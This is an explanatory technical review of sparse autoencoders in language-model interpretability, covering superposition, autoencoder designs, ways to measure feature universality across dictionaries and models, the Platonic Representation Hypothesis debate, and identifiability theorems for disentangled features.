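# Universality and disentanglement in sparse-autoencoder features: the assumptions, the evidence and the risk of misleading interpretations

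## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what is assumed about its features?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list learned in training. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by looking inside them, use sparse autoencoders mostly on language models. They give the directions names such as "legal language" or "Arabic text", watch for them while the model runs, and sometimes turn one up to see how the output changes. These uses depend on assumptions about what the directions are, and some of those assumptions are much better supported than others.

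A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The numbers at any point in the network are its activations. Some are the outputs of neurons, individual units inside a layer that each produce one number per token.

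Neurons that stand for only one thing exist, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and look for a better unit of analysis than the neuron because of them.

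### Superposition

The explanation that motivates sparse autoencoders comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On their account a network stores its features, the units of information it works with, as directions: each feature is a fixed pattern across many neurons. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, then the activation vector is

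x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Superposition is the use of these extra directions to represent features. It causes interference: when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up some of it. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many plausible features are very sparse; a minor public figure, for example, may appear less than once in a million tokens.

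Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, the networks represented more of them, using overlapping directions. These were toy networks with features chosen by the experimenters, who thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

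Superposition also doesn't account for every polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues eliminated superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They explain why with a small calculation. Suppose four equally common features never occur together, each points to a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires on two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, which lowers the average loss to ln 2, about 0.7.

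### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If superposition is roughly right, one can try to undo it by finding a list of directions, longer than the number of dimensions, such that every activation vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. A sparse autoencoder has two parts for this, an encoder and a decoder:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation vector, with n numbers, and z is a vector with M numbers, where M is usually much larger than n. The matrices E and D and the offsets b and c are learned, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry zᵢ is the activation of one latent. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is that latent's decoder direction, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore c plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the few latents that are active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss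 small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes activity in z, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for their 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

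Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder over more powerful methods for finding sparse sums, partly because it scales and partly because they were concerned that a stronger method might extract features that the model itself, built from similarly simple maps, could not access.

The main designs differ in σ and S. In the original design, σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and S(z) is the sum of the activations, called the L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. With one active latent whose true strength is a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent comes out too weak. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another problem, which is that halving the activations and doubling the length of the decoder directions halves the penalty without changing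 the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one.

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK function keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so L0, the average number of latents active on one input, is k. This removes the shrinkage, but whether a latent is active now depends on how strong the other latents are, which makes it harder to monitor one latent by itself. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4o with k = 64, then replaced TopK with JumpReLU to compute each latent independently.

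JumpReLU sets an entry to zero if it is below a threshold θ and leaves it unchanged if it is above. Rajamanoharan and colleagues learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalize the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. The threshold helps when an entry is slightly above zero even though the corresponding feature is absent. ReLU keeps these false activations. Lowering the offset b would remove them but would also subtract the same amount from every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes them and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK ones at equal L0, but human raters found randomly chosen latents from the two designs about equally interpretable.

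### An example in two dimensions

Three features in a plane are enough to show the machinery working and failing. Shi and colleagues use unit directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two directions is −½. Let the encoder be the transposed decoder followed by ReLU, with no offsets. Each latent's activation is then the dot product of x with its own direction, or zero if that product is negative.

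| True strengths | Activation vector x | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With one feature active at strength 2, the interference on the other two latents is negative, so ReLU removes it and all three feature values are recovered exactly from two dimensions. With two features active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading by half, so both come out at 0.5. A decoder that searched for the sparsest combination could still get the right answer in this case. With all three active at equal strength, the vectors cancel, so the result is identical to an empty input and no decoder can recover the features.

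Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes x. The strengths (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) therefore produce the same vector, and only the assumption that few features are active at once gives a reason to prefer the first. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, exactly one is active on about 3 inputs in 100, and two or more are active together on about 3 in 10,000. The simple encoder is then nearly always right. However, this encoder is given the directions, while an autoencoder trained on a real model has to learn them, and proofs that it will learn the right ones hold only under particular conditions.

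### From latents to features

The loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. A researcher chooses the number of latents, M, and training produces that many whatever the model contains. Many of them may never be active. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. Shi and colleagues add that 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features. Many researchers therefore use "latent" for the unit in the autoencoder and "feature" for the unit that the model itself represents, and treat a match between them as a claim that needs evidence. A concept, such as past tense, is distinct from both because it is a property that a person can name.

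The word "feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favoured the one that defines a feature as anything a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron.

Researchers usually make two assumptions about a sparse autoencoder's features. Universality means that the same features recur across training runs, dictionary sizes, data, layers or models. Disentanglement means that each latent carries one concept and that altering the latent changes only that concept. Researchers seldom justify either assumption when they rely on it, because both are built into routine steps.

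To label a latent, a researcher collects the passages on which it is most active, reads them or has a language model read them, and writes a short description. Researchers then use that description for the latent on every input, including the many weak activations that nobody looked at. This assumes disentanglement, and Gao and colleagues describe a case in which it misleads. A latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the much broader description "stop" scored highly on an automated test. The test mostly checked whether the description covered the cases where the latent was active, and gave too little weight to whether it also covered cases where the latent was inactive.

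Reusing the label on new data or in another model assumes universality. A team may name a latent on web text and then monitor it in customer chats, or expect to find the same feature in next year's model. Olah (2023), who co-wrote both Anthropic papers above, says in *Interpretability Dreams* that each feature discovered gives researchers a stable foothold in models they study later. This is true only if those models also have the feature.

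Claims of absence are harder to justify. If a search through a dictionary turns up no latent for sarcasm, concluding that the model does not represent sarcasm assumes that every other adequate dictionary would also lack such a latent. Finally, steering requires disentanglement in the causal sense. The researcher replaces x with x + αdᵢ, where α sets the steering strength, and expects only the labelled aspect of the output to change.

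### One true list, or one useful list among several

How much these habits matter depends on what researchers hope to get from a dictionary. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, and proposed to get them with a method that could "identify and enumerate over all features". They expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, since a model that represents the world must also represent bad behaviour. They therefore hoped to go through the complete list and show that no deception feature takes part in certain computations. Olah likewise hoped that a complete set of features might one day support claims such as "a model will never lie", but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

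Such hopes rest on the strong assumption that a model has one true list of features and that a good enough autoencoder will recover it. Paulo and Belrose (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, and credit the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, who criticised the strong feature hypothesis in 2024. The assumption combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. There is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything that way, or that every direction has a meaning a person could state.

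Concepts have no natural level of detail, so "dog" could be one feature or a separate feature for each breed. Elhage and colleagues mention a similar case from neuroscience, with four shapes in four colours. A code could have sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, or eight, four for shape and four for colour. Both describe the objects completely. The sixteen-unit code needs only one active unit per object and the eight-unit code needs two, so a preference for sparsity favours the longer list even if the model represents shape and colour separately. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own latent, but would explain nothing. A longer list of features is therefore not necessarily closer to the true one.

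Another difficulty is that some variables are internal to the computation and correspond to nothing outside it. A counter in a program has a clear job, but someone who saw only the texts on which it was high would struggle to name it. Some knowledge may have no variable at all. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a deep search through possible continuations favoured it, and the reason need not be stored anywhere that a researcher could read. Language models have no built-in search of this kind, so the chess example shows only that a system can have a competence without a feature for it. That still weakens any guarantee based on going through a list of features, since a model could have a behaviour that even a complete list would miss.

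These arguments don't rule out more modest uses. Someone who wants to detect one known kind of bad behaviour needs one reliable latent, not a complete inventory. The pragmatic reading treats a dictionary as one useful decomposition of the activations among several possible ones. Paulo and Belrose adopted this reading after finding that autoencoders which differed only in their random starting weights learned partly different latents. On this reading, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, a label is valid only for the dictionary and data it was tested on, and a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

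Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They called their position agnostic, but thought that the discovery of similar features in different models favoured the first view, because it suggested that features have some existence beyond any single model.

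## What does it mean for a feature to be universal?

The claim that a feature is universal is incomplete unless it specifies what changed and what stayed the same. The feature may recur across autoencoders that differ only in their starting weights, or across autoencoders trained on different language models. Two latents may match because they point in the same direction, fire on the same words, or play the same role in the model's computation. Good evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another.

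### What changes and what stays the same

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) lists what can vary between two networks: the seed, size and architecture, the amount, order and content of the data, and training choices such as the loss function and later fine-tuning. Autoencoders can also differ in their own seed, dictionary size and training data, and in the layer they read. "Different seeds" can therefore refer to the autoencoders or to the language models. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds on one language model receive the same activations, but two language models trained from different seeds produce different activations even if they share a design and a training set. Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest possible change, so that agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit for agreement under larger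 changes.

The strictest criterion for universality is that two latents have the same decoder direction. Decoder directions can be compared only if both latents are in the same space, as they are for two autoencoders trained on one layer of one model. Layers that share a residual stream can also be compared, with some caution. Two different models usually have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the tenth coordinate in one model does not correspond to the tenth in the other.

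Firing patterns are easier to compare, because any two models can read the same text. Features could also be matched by their relations to one another. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) mention latents for the months, which earlier researchers found arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. The circle recurs even though its directions lie in a different, unrelated space in each model. Lan and colleagues call features that match in this way "analogous".

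A feature's causal role, meaning how the output changes when someone alters the feature, is separate from all of these. Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons that raise the probability that the next token is a year, such as 1970, and others that lower it. The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token is a year. Two neurons could therefore fire on much the same inputs but push the output in opposite directions. Similarly, two networks could both sort every list correctly but use different algorithms.

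What stays the same determines what a researcher can reuse, and what changes determines how far.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a researcher could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder seed | Direction | Retrain the autoencoder and keep the old steering vector |
| Dictionary size | Firing pattern | Treat a label's level of detail as more than a result of the chosen size |
| Autoencoder's training data | Firing pattern | Carry a label from a dictionary trained on web text to one trained on chats |
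| Layer | Direction | Follow one feature through the residual stream with a single vector |
| Language model | Firing pattern | Label a latent once and give its partner in another model the same label |
| Language model | Relations | Fit a map between two models on some features and use it to transfer others, including steering vectors |
| Language model | Causal role | Expect an intervention tested in one model to work in the other |

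Claims of universality also differ in strength. A catalogue of features is useful even if only some of them recur, but claims that a feature is absent require all features to recur. The share that recurs can also depend on which dictionary the comparison starts from. A large dictionary might contain a match for every latent in a small one, even though most of the large dictionary's latents have no match in the small one.

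### From convergent learning to universal neurons

The question is older than sparse autoencoders. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different seeds to find out whether they would learn the same internal units. All four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Each unit in one network was matched with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some units had a nearly perfect match and others had no close match. Li and colleagues also found groups of units that spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in several networks, although the individual directions differed.

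In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as a general hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.) They called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. The evidence was mainly that they had seen two kinds of low-level detector, for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in several families of vision model. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons carry over between models and others don't.

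Gurnee and colleagues tested universality in single neurons by comparing GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed, using a sample of 100 million tokens. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had a counterpart in the other four models that passed their threshold. In a smaller model, the share was 4.16%. They concede that no principled threshold exists, so these percentages could change considerably with a different one. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. For 18 of the 26 English letters, for instance, a neuron responded to the letter by itself and, less strongly, to tokens beginning with it.

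A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that over 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later points in training, and that deleting them makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. The deletion result shows that these neurons matter in their own model, but not that matched neurons in different models do the same job.

The low count is evidence against the neuron as the shared unit, but features could still be universal as directions across many neurons.

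### How to compare two dictionaries

The most direct way to compare two dictionaries is by their decoder directions. If dᵢ is a unit-length direction from one dictionary and eⱼ is one from the other, their cosine similarity is the dot product dᵢ·eⱼ, which is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each dᵢ, the researcher finds the maximum cosine similarity over all eⱼ and counts the latent as shared if it exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. The calculation leaves out the encoder, so two latents with the same direction may still fire on different inputs.

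It also needs a chance level, because one of the thousands of candidates will always be the closest match to a latent. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and 32,768 others is about 0.15, rising to about 0.17 with a million others, so 0.7 is far above chance. Real activations vary more along some dimensions than others, which raises the chance level, so random directions with the same spread as the data are a stricter baseline.

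Activation correlation compares firing patterns instead. The researcher runs both models on the same tokens, records latent i's activation zᵢ and latent j's activation yⱼ at each token, and computes

ρ = average of (zᵢ − mean of zᵢ)(yⱼ − mean of yⱼ), divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

The result doesn't depend on how strongly either latent fires overall, and it can be computed across models that split text into the same tokens. It gives no information about directions or effects. It can also be high for features that differ in meaning. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which fire on many of the same pictures.

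Gurnee and colleagues built their baseline by replacing the second model's neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer and searching for the best correlation again. They subtracted this baseline from the original correlation, averaged the difference over the four other models, and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. If the random mixtures had matched equally well, the individual neurons would not have been special.

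Some correlations between models come from the way a dictionary was trained. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs that learn one dictionary for four language models at once. When a joint vote across the models determines which latents are active, the latents fire together by construction. One design had the highest correlations under joint voting, but not when latents were selected separately for each model. The paper also tests separately whether the same latents are selected across models, whether their activation strengths correlate and whether the same description fits, since a dictionary could pass one of these tests and fail another.

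Neither cosine similarity nor correlation determines which latents to pair. Matching each latent to its most similar counterpart can give several latents the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A₁ has similarity 0.9 with B₁ and 0.8 with B₂, while A₂ has 0.8 with B₁ and 0.1 with B₂. Best-match pairing matches both A₁ and A₂ to B₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

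One-to-one matching counts any difference in the number of units as a mismatch. Li and colleagues imagine two networks that represent human faces in the same subspace, one with six units and the other with five. Five pairs may fit well, but the sixth unit must be paired with an almost unrelated one. Best matching tends to overstate similarity, since its average score is never lower than that of a one-to-one assignment. A suitable baseline is the score from the same matching procedure on a random dictionary of the same size.

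Two further measures compare relations among latents, and both require the latents to be paired first. Each dictionary is a matrix with one latent per row, and paired latents occupy the same row position in their matrices. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps only the main directions along which the rows of each matrix vary. It then takes a weighted sum of the remaining columns in each matrix, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across rows. It repeats this with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average correlation. Because the weights can take any values, a rotated copy of a dictionary gets a perfect score, so SVCCA can't show that any single direction is shared.

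Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, computes the distance between every pair of latents in one dictionary and between their partners in the other, then correlates the two lists of distances. The score does not depend on the directions themselves or on the overall scale. A thousand latents give 499,500 distances, so a few misplaced latents hardly affect the score.

The natural baseline for both measures is to shuffle the pairing many times and recompute the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows why the chance level is not zero. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with p and q dimensions and unit variance, the expected sum of squared covariances is pq/(n − 1), so wider models can score higher even when they have nothing in common. Choosing the best pair of layers raises the chance level further, because two models with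 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure on shuffled data, including the search for the maximum, and count only what exceeds the resulting chance level.

Lan and colleagues combine several of these steps. They pair each latent with the one in the other model that has the highest activation correlation. They then discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and keep only pairs that share a keyword among their five strongest tokens. Finally, they apply SVCCA and RSA to the decoder directions of the remaining pairs. The filtering raises the scores, so the results describe well-matched latents and provide little evidence about the rest of either dictionary. The comparison with shuffled pairs can show that the selected latents are arranged more similarly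 in the two models than chance would predict, but this does not establish that the arrangements are very similar.

### An example in a plane

One dictionary contains the three directions from the earlier worked example, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another contains directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The cosines between the two dictionaries' directions are as follows.

| | 60° | 180° | 300° |
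|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 240° | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every latent's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the Hungarian algorithm cannot improve on that. With a threshold of 0.7, the two dictionaries share no latents. Yet both span the plane, and each direction in one is the sum of two directions in the other. For example, the unit vector at 60 degrees is the sum of the unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees. Either dictionary can reconstruct any point in the plane with at most two active latents.

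Whether one dictionary is better depends on the data. If all inputs lie along 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first dictionary needs one latent per input and the second needs two, so the first is sparser. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the dictionaries do equally well, and training could end with either of them or with any rotation in between. Whether two trained dictionaries pass a threshold of 0.7 would then depend on chance. A randomly rotated copy of the first dictionary has a best cosine of 0.83 on average and passes about three times in four.

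The other measures give conflicting results for the same pair. With evenly spread inputs and the simple encoder from the earlier example, the best activation correlation is about 0.34. All distances within each dictionary are equal, so the arrangements are identical, but RSA is undefined because a correlation requires variation. SVCCA gives a perfect 1, but only the shuffled baseline shows that this score is uninformative. Any other pairing would also score 1, as would almost any other triangle, because three points in two dimensions leave SVCCA enough freedom to align them.

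The second dictionary is the first one with every direction reversed. Activations can't be negative, so the latent at 0 degrees and the latent at 180 degrees never fire on the same input. A researcher who ignored signs would mistakenly find three perfect matches.

A count of zero shared latents is therefore correct about the individual units but misleading about the information they carry. Li and colleagues found shared subspaces, which suggests that something similar can happen in real networks. When two dictionaries fail to match, it is worth checking whether groups of latents in one can reconstruct the corresponding latents in the other.

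### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The broadest version of universality concerns whole models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They argue that pictures and captions are produced by the same world, and that the more tasks a model has to solve, the fewer representations can solve them all.

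Huh and colleagues define agreement between models by the similarities between inputs, rather than by individual features. A model f turns each input into a vector, and the similarity of two inputs is f(xᵢ)·f(xⱼ). To compare an image model with a language model, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the 10 nearest pictures according to the image model and the 10 nearest captions according to the language model, and measured the overlap. Better language models had more overlap with image models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also resembled one another more.

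Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 pictures are too few to test fine detail. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may just be the only other vehicles in the collection. With more pictures to compare, the image model's nearest neighbours may be cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the image and language models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. The overlap between text and images stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead, which means the models match on broad categories.

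The size of the gap depends on the measure. With long captions, agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models on centered kernel alignment, but only 51–58% on representational similarity analysis (RSA). Centered kernel alignment is dominated by the main directions of variation. Gröger and colleagues reported that most evidence for global convergence disappears after correction for chance, while similarity between local neighbourhoods remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the sample, so even the local comparison was coarse.

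They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recover the trend with better captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between test performance and agreement with a vision model was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, compared with 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. It was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length doesn't explain the improvement. However, Herbst and colleagues also used samples of 1,024, so the objection about fine detail still applies.

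Scale may not drive the agreement either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a 109-million-parameter text model, trained to predict representations instead of words, that agrees with vision models more closely than a 72-billion-parameter language model does. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations, because their data differ in ways that scale will not remove. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the conceptual objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing.

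Most of this dispute is about text and images, but most comparisons of autoencoder latents involve two language models, which agree much more closely. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ordered the captions within a category in nearly the same way, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. But even perfect agreement would not show that the latents match. If two models gave identical similarities for all inputs, the activations of one would be a rotated copy of the other's, and a dictionary for one would work for the other after the same rotation. Two separately trained dictionaries could still differ, as the two in the plane do. They would match only if autoencoders trained on the same activations found the same latents.

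## Why are features assumed to be disentangled, and when is that provable?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations will reliably find the same latents only if the activations have a single best sparse decomposition and training reaches it. Disentanglement also depends on this, because if many decompositions fit equally well, there is no reason to expect training to find the one that separates the model's features. A decomposition is called identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, except for the order and scale of the latents.

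### Detecting one concept and changing one concept

The term "disentangled" comes from research on images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the idea that a few factors, such as what an object is and where it stands, generate each picture. A disentangled representation separates these factors, so that changing one factor changes one coordinate. They add that no formal definition is widely accepted.

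Sparse autoencoders combine this idea with the linear representation hypothesis, the earlier account of features as summed directions. If the hypothesis is right, a method that looks for sparse sums of directions should separate the features. Sparse autoencoders did find latents that people could name and use to control the output, but Dorrell (2026) warns in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that such results also reflect the assumptions built into the method.

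In the image models, a decoder turned the coordinates back into a picture, so a researcher could change one coordinate and see how the picture changed. A sparse autoencoder's decoder only rebuilds the activation vector, which the language model's later layers turn into text. A latent that detects only one feature can therefore still have entangled effects on the text. For example, a latent might fire only on past-tense verbs, but adding its direction might also make the text more formal because later layers use that direction for both. The theorems below cover whether latents match the features in the activations, but not what later layers do with them. Even the strongest theorem therefore does not guarantee that steering with a latent will change only one property of the text.

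### The rotation argument

Suppose two numbers determine every picture in a collection: u sets the size of a square and v its brightness. They are independent, and both follow the standard bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Now define

p = (u + v)/√2, q = (v − u)/√2

Replacing u and v with p and q rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The probability of a pair (u, v) depends only on u² + v², which equals p² + q², so p and q are also independent and follow the same bell curve as u and v. A program could draw the same collection of pictures from p and q, because u = (p − q)/√2 and v = (p + q)/√2. But p and q mix the two factors, so raising the size by one unit changes both of them by about 0.71. A representation that is disentangled for one pair is therefore entangled for the other, and a method given only the pictures cannot determine which pair is the real one.

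Locatello and colleagues prove that this happens for any set of two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. Infinitely many ways of remixing the factors leave their distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. If the factors are not Gaussian, one can stretch each one into a Gaussian, rotate, and stretch back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help.

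The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that favours the true factors. Locatello and colleagues used existing methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without using the known factors. They concluded that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the method and the data, and that researchers should state them.

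### How sparsity helps

The argument does not apply to sparse autoencoders because they make two such assumptions. The first is that the decoder is linear, which rules out the stretching but still allows linear mixing, such as the rotation itself. The second is that the features are sparse and therefore not Gaussian, so a rotation changes the distribution of the data.

Suppose that u and v are each zero on 90% of inputs, independently of each other. A scatter plot of the inputs looks like a cross, with most points at the centre and nearly all the rest along the two axes. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the arms of the cross no longer lie along the axes, so almost every nonzero input has two nonzero coordinates. The average number of nonzero coordinates per input rises from 0.2 to 0.38. A preference for few nonzero coordinates therefore selects u and v. This is consistent with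 a classical result from 1994, cited by Locatello and colleagues, that independent, non-Gaussian sources can be recovered if they are mixed linearly.

That result does not cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions and even someone who knows the dictionary may be unable to tell which features are active. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard condition for ruling out this ambiguity. It uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active latents each, because the difference between the codes would make some set of at most 2m directions linearly dependent. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, any two are independent but all three sum to zero, so the spark is 3 and the condition covers only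 inputs with a single active feature.

Uniqueness of the codes for a known dictionary is only part of the problem, since an autoencoder has to learn the dictionary as well.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the linear representation hypothesis into a postulate and work out its consequences. Every representation x is exactly a sum of strengths times directions, f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, as in the earlier account of superposition. There are N features in all, no strength is negative, and at most K strengths are above zero on any input. The directions must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry property. If W is the matrix of directions, then

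‖Wv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is a stronger form of the spark condition. Different codes must produce vectors that are different by at least a set proportion, so the features can be read off from x.

The first theorem also requires richness, meaning that every set of K features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough not to fall into a few lower-dimensional patterns. Under these conditions, any dictionary that reproduces every representation exactly needs at least K active directions on some input. If it has even one direction fewer than the true dictionary, it needs at least 2K. For example, if K is 64, a dictionary with 99,999 directions instead of 100,000 needs at least 128 active latents on some input. An exact dictionary with the same N and K as the true one is identical to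 it except for the order of its entries.

Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with an invented word. Someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk might save space by defining "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree by itself, they would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and would end up with as many words as before and longer descriptions. The proof generalizes this by linking each true direction to the rival directions that rebuild it. It then shows that if the rival stays below 2K, each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least N directions.

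The postulate assumes that language models have atomic features, so the theorem does not show that they do. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conclusion is so strong that it could even be taken as evidence against the postulate, since autoencoders with different seeds learn partly different latents. They reply with a second theorem, the recovery principle, which covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right.

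Suppose that exactly K features are active on every input, that each feature regularly appears without each of the others, and that feature strengths are spread over their whole range. Then a dictionary with M latents, fewer than N, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible contains a close match, in both direction and firing pattern, for every feature that is common enough. A feature is common enough if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the M most common. A larger dictionary lowers this threshold, so it recovers more features, starting with the most common.

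The proof finds the direction of a single feature by comparing groups of features. Inputs that contain only "tree" and "sidewalk" fill a plane, and a good dictionary must have two latents that span nearly the same plane. "Tree" and "bicycle" give another plane. These two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of "tree".

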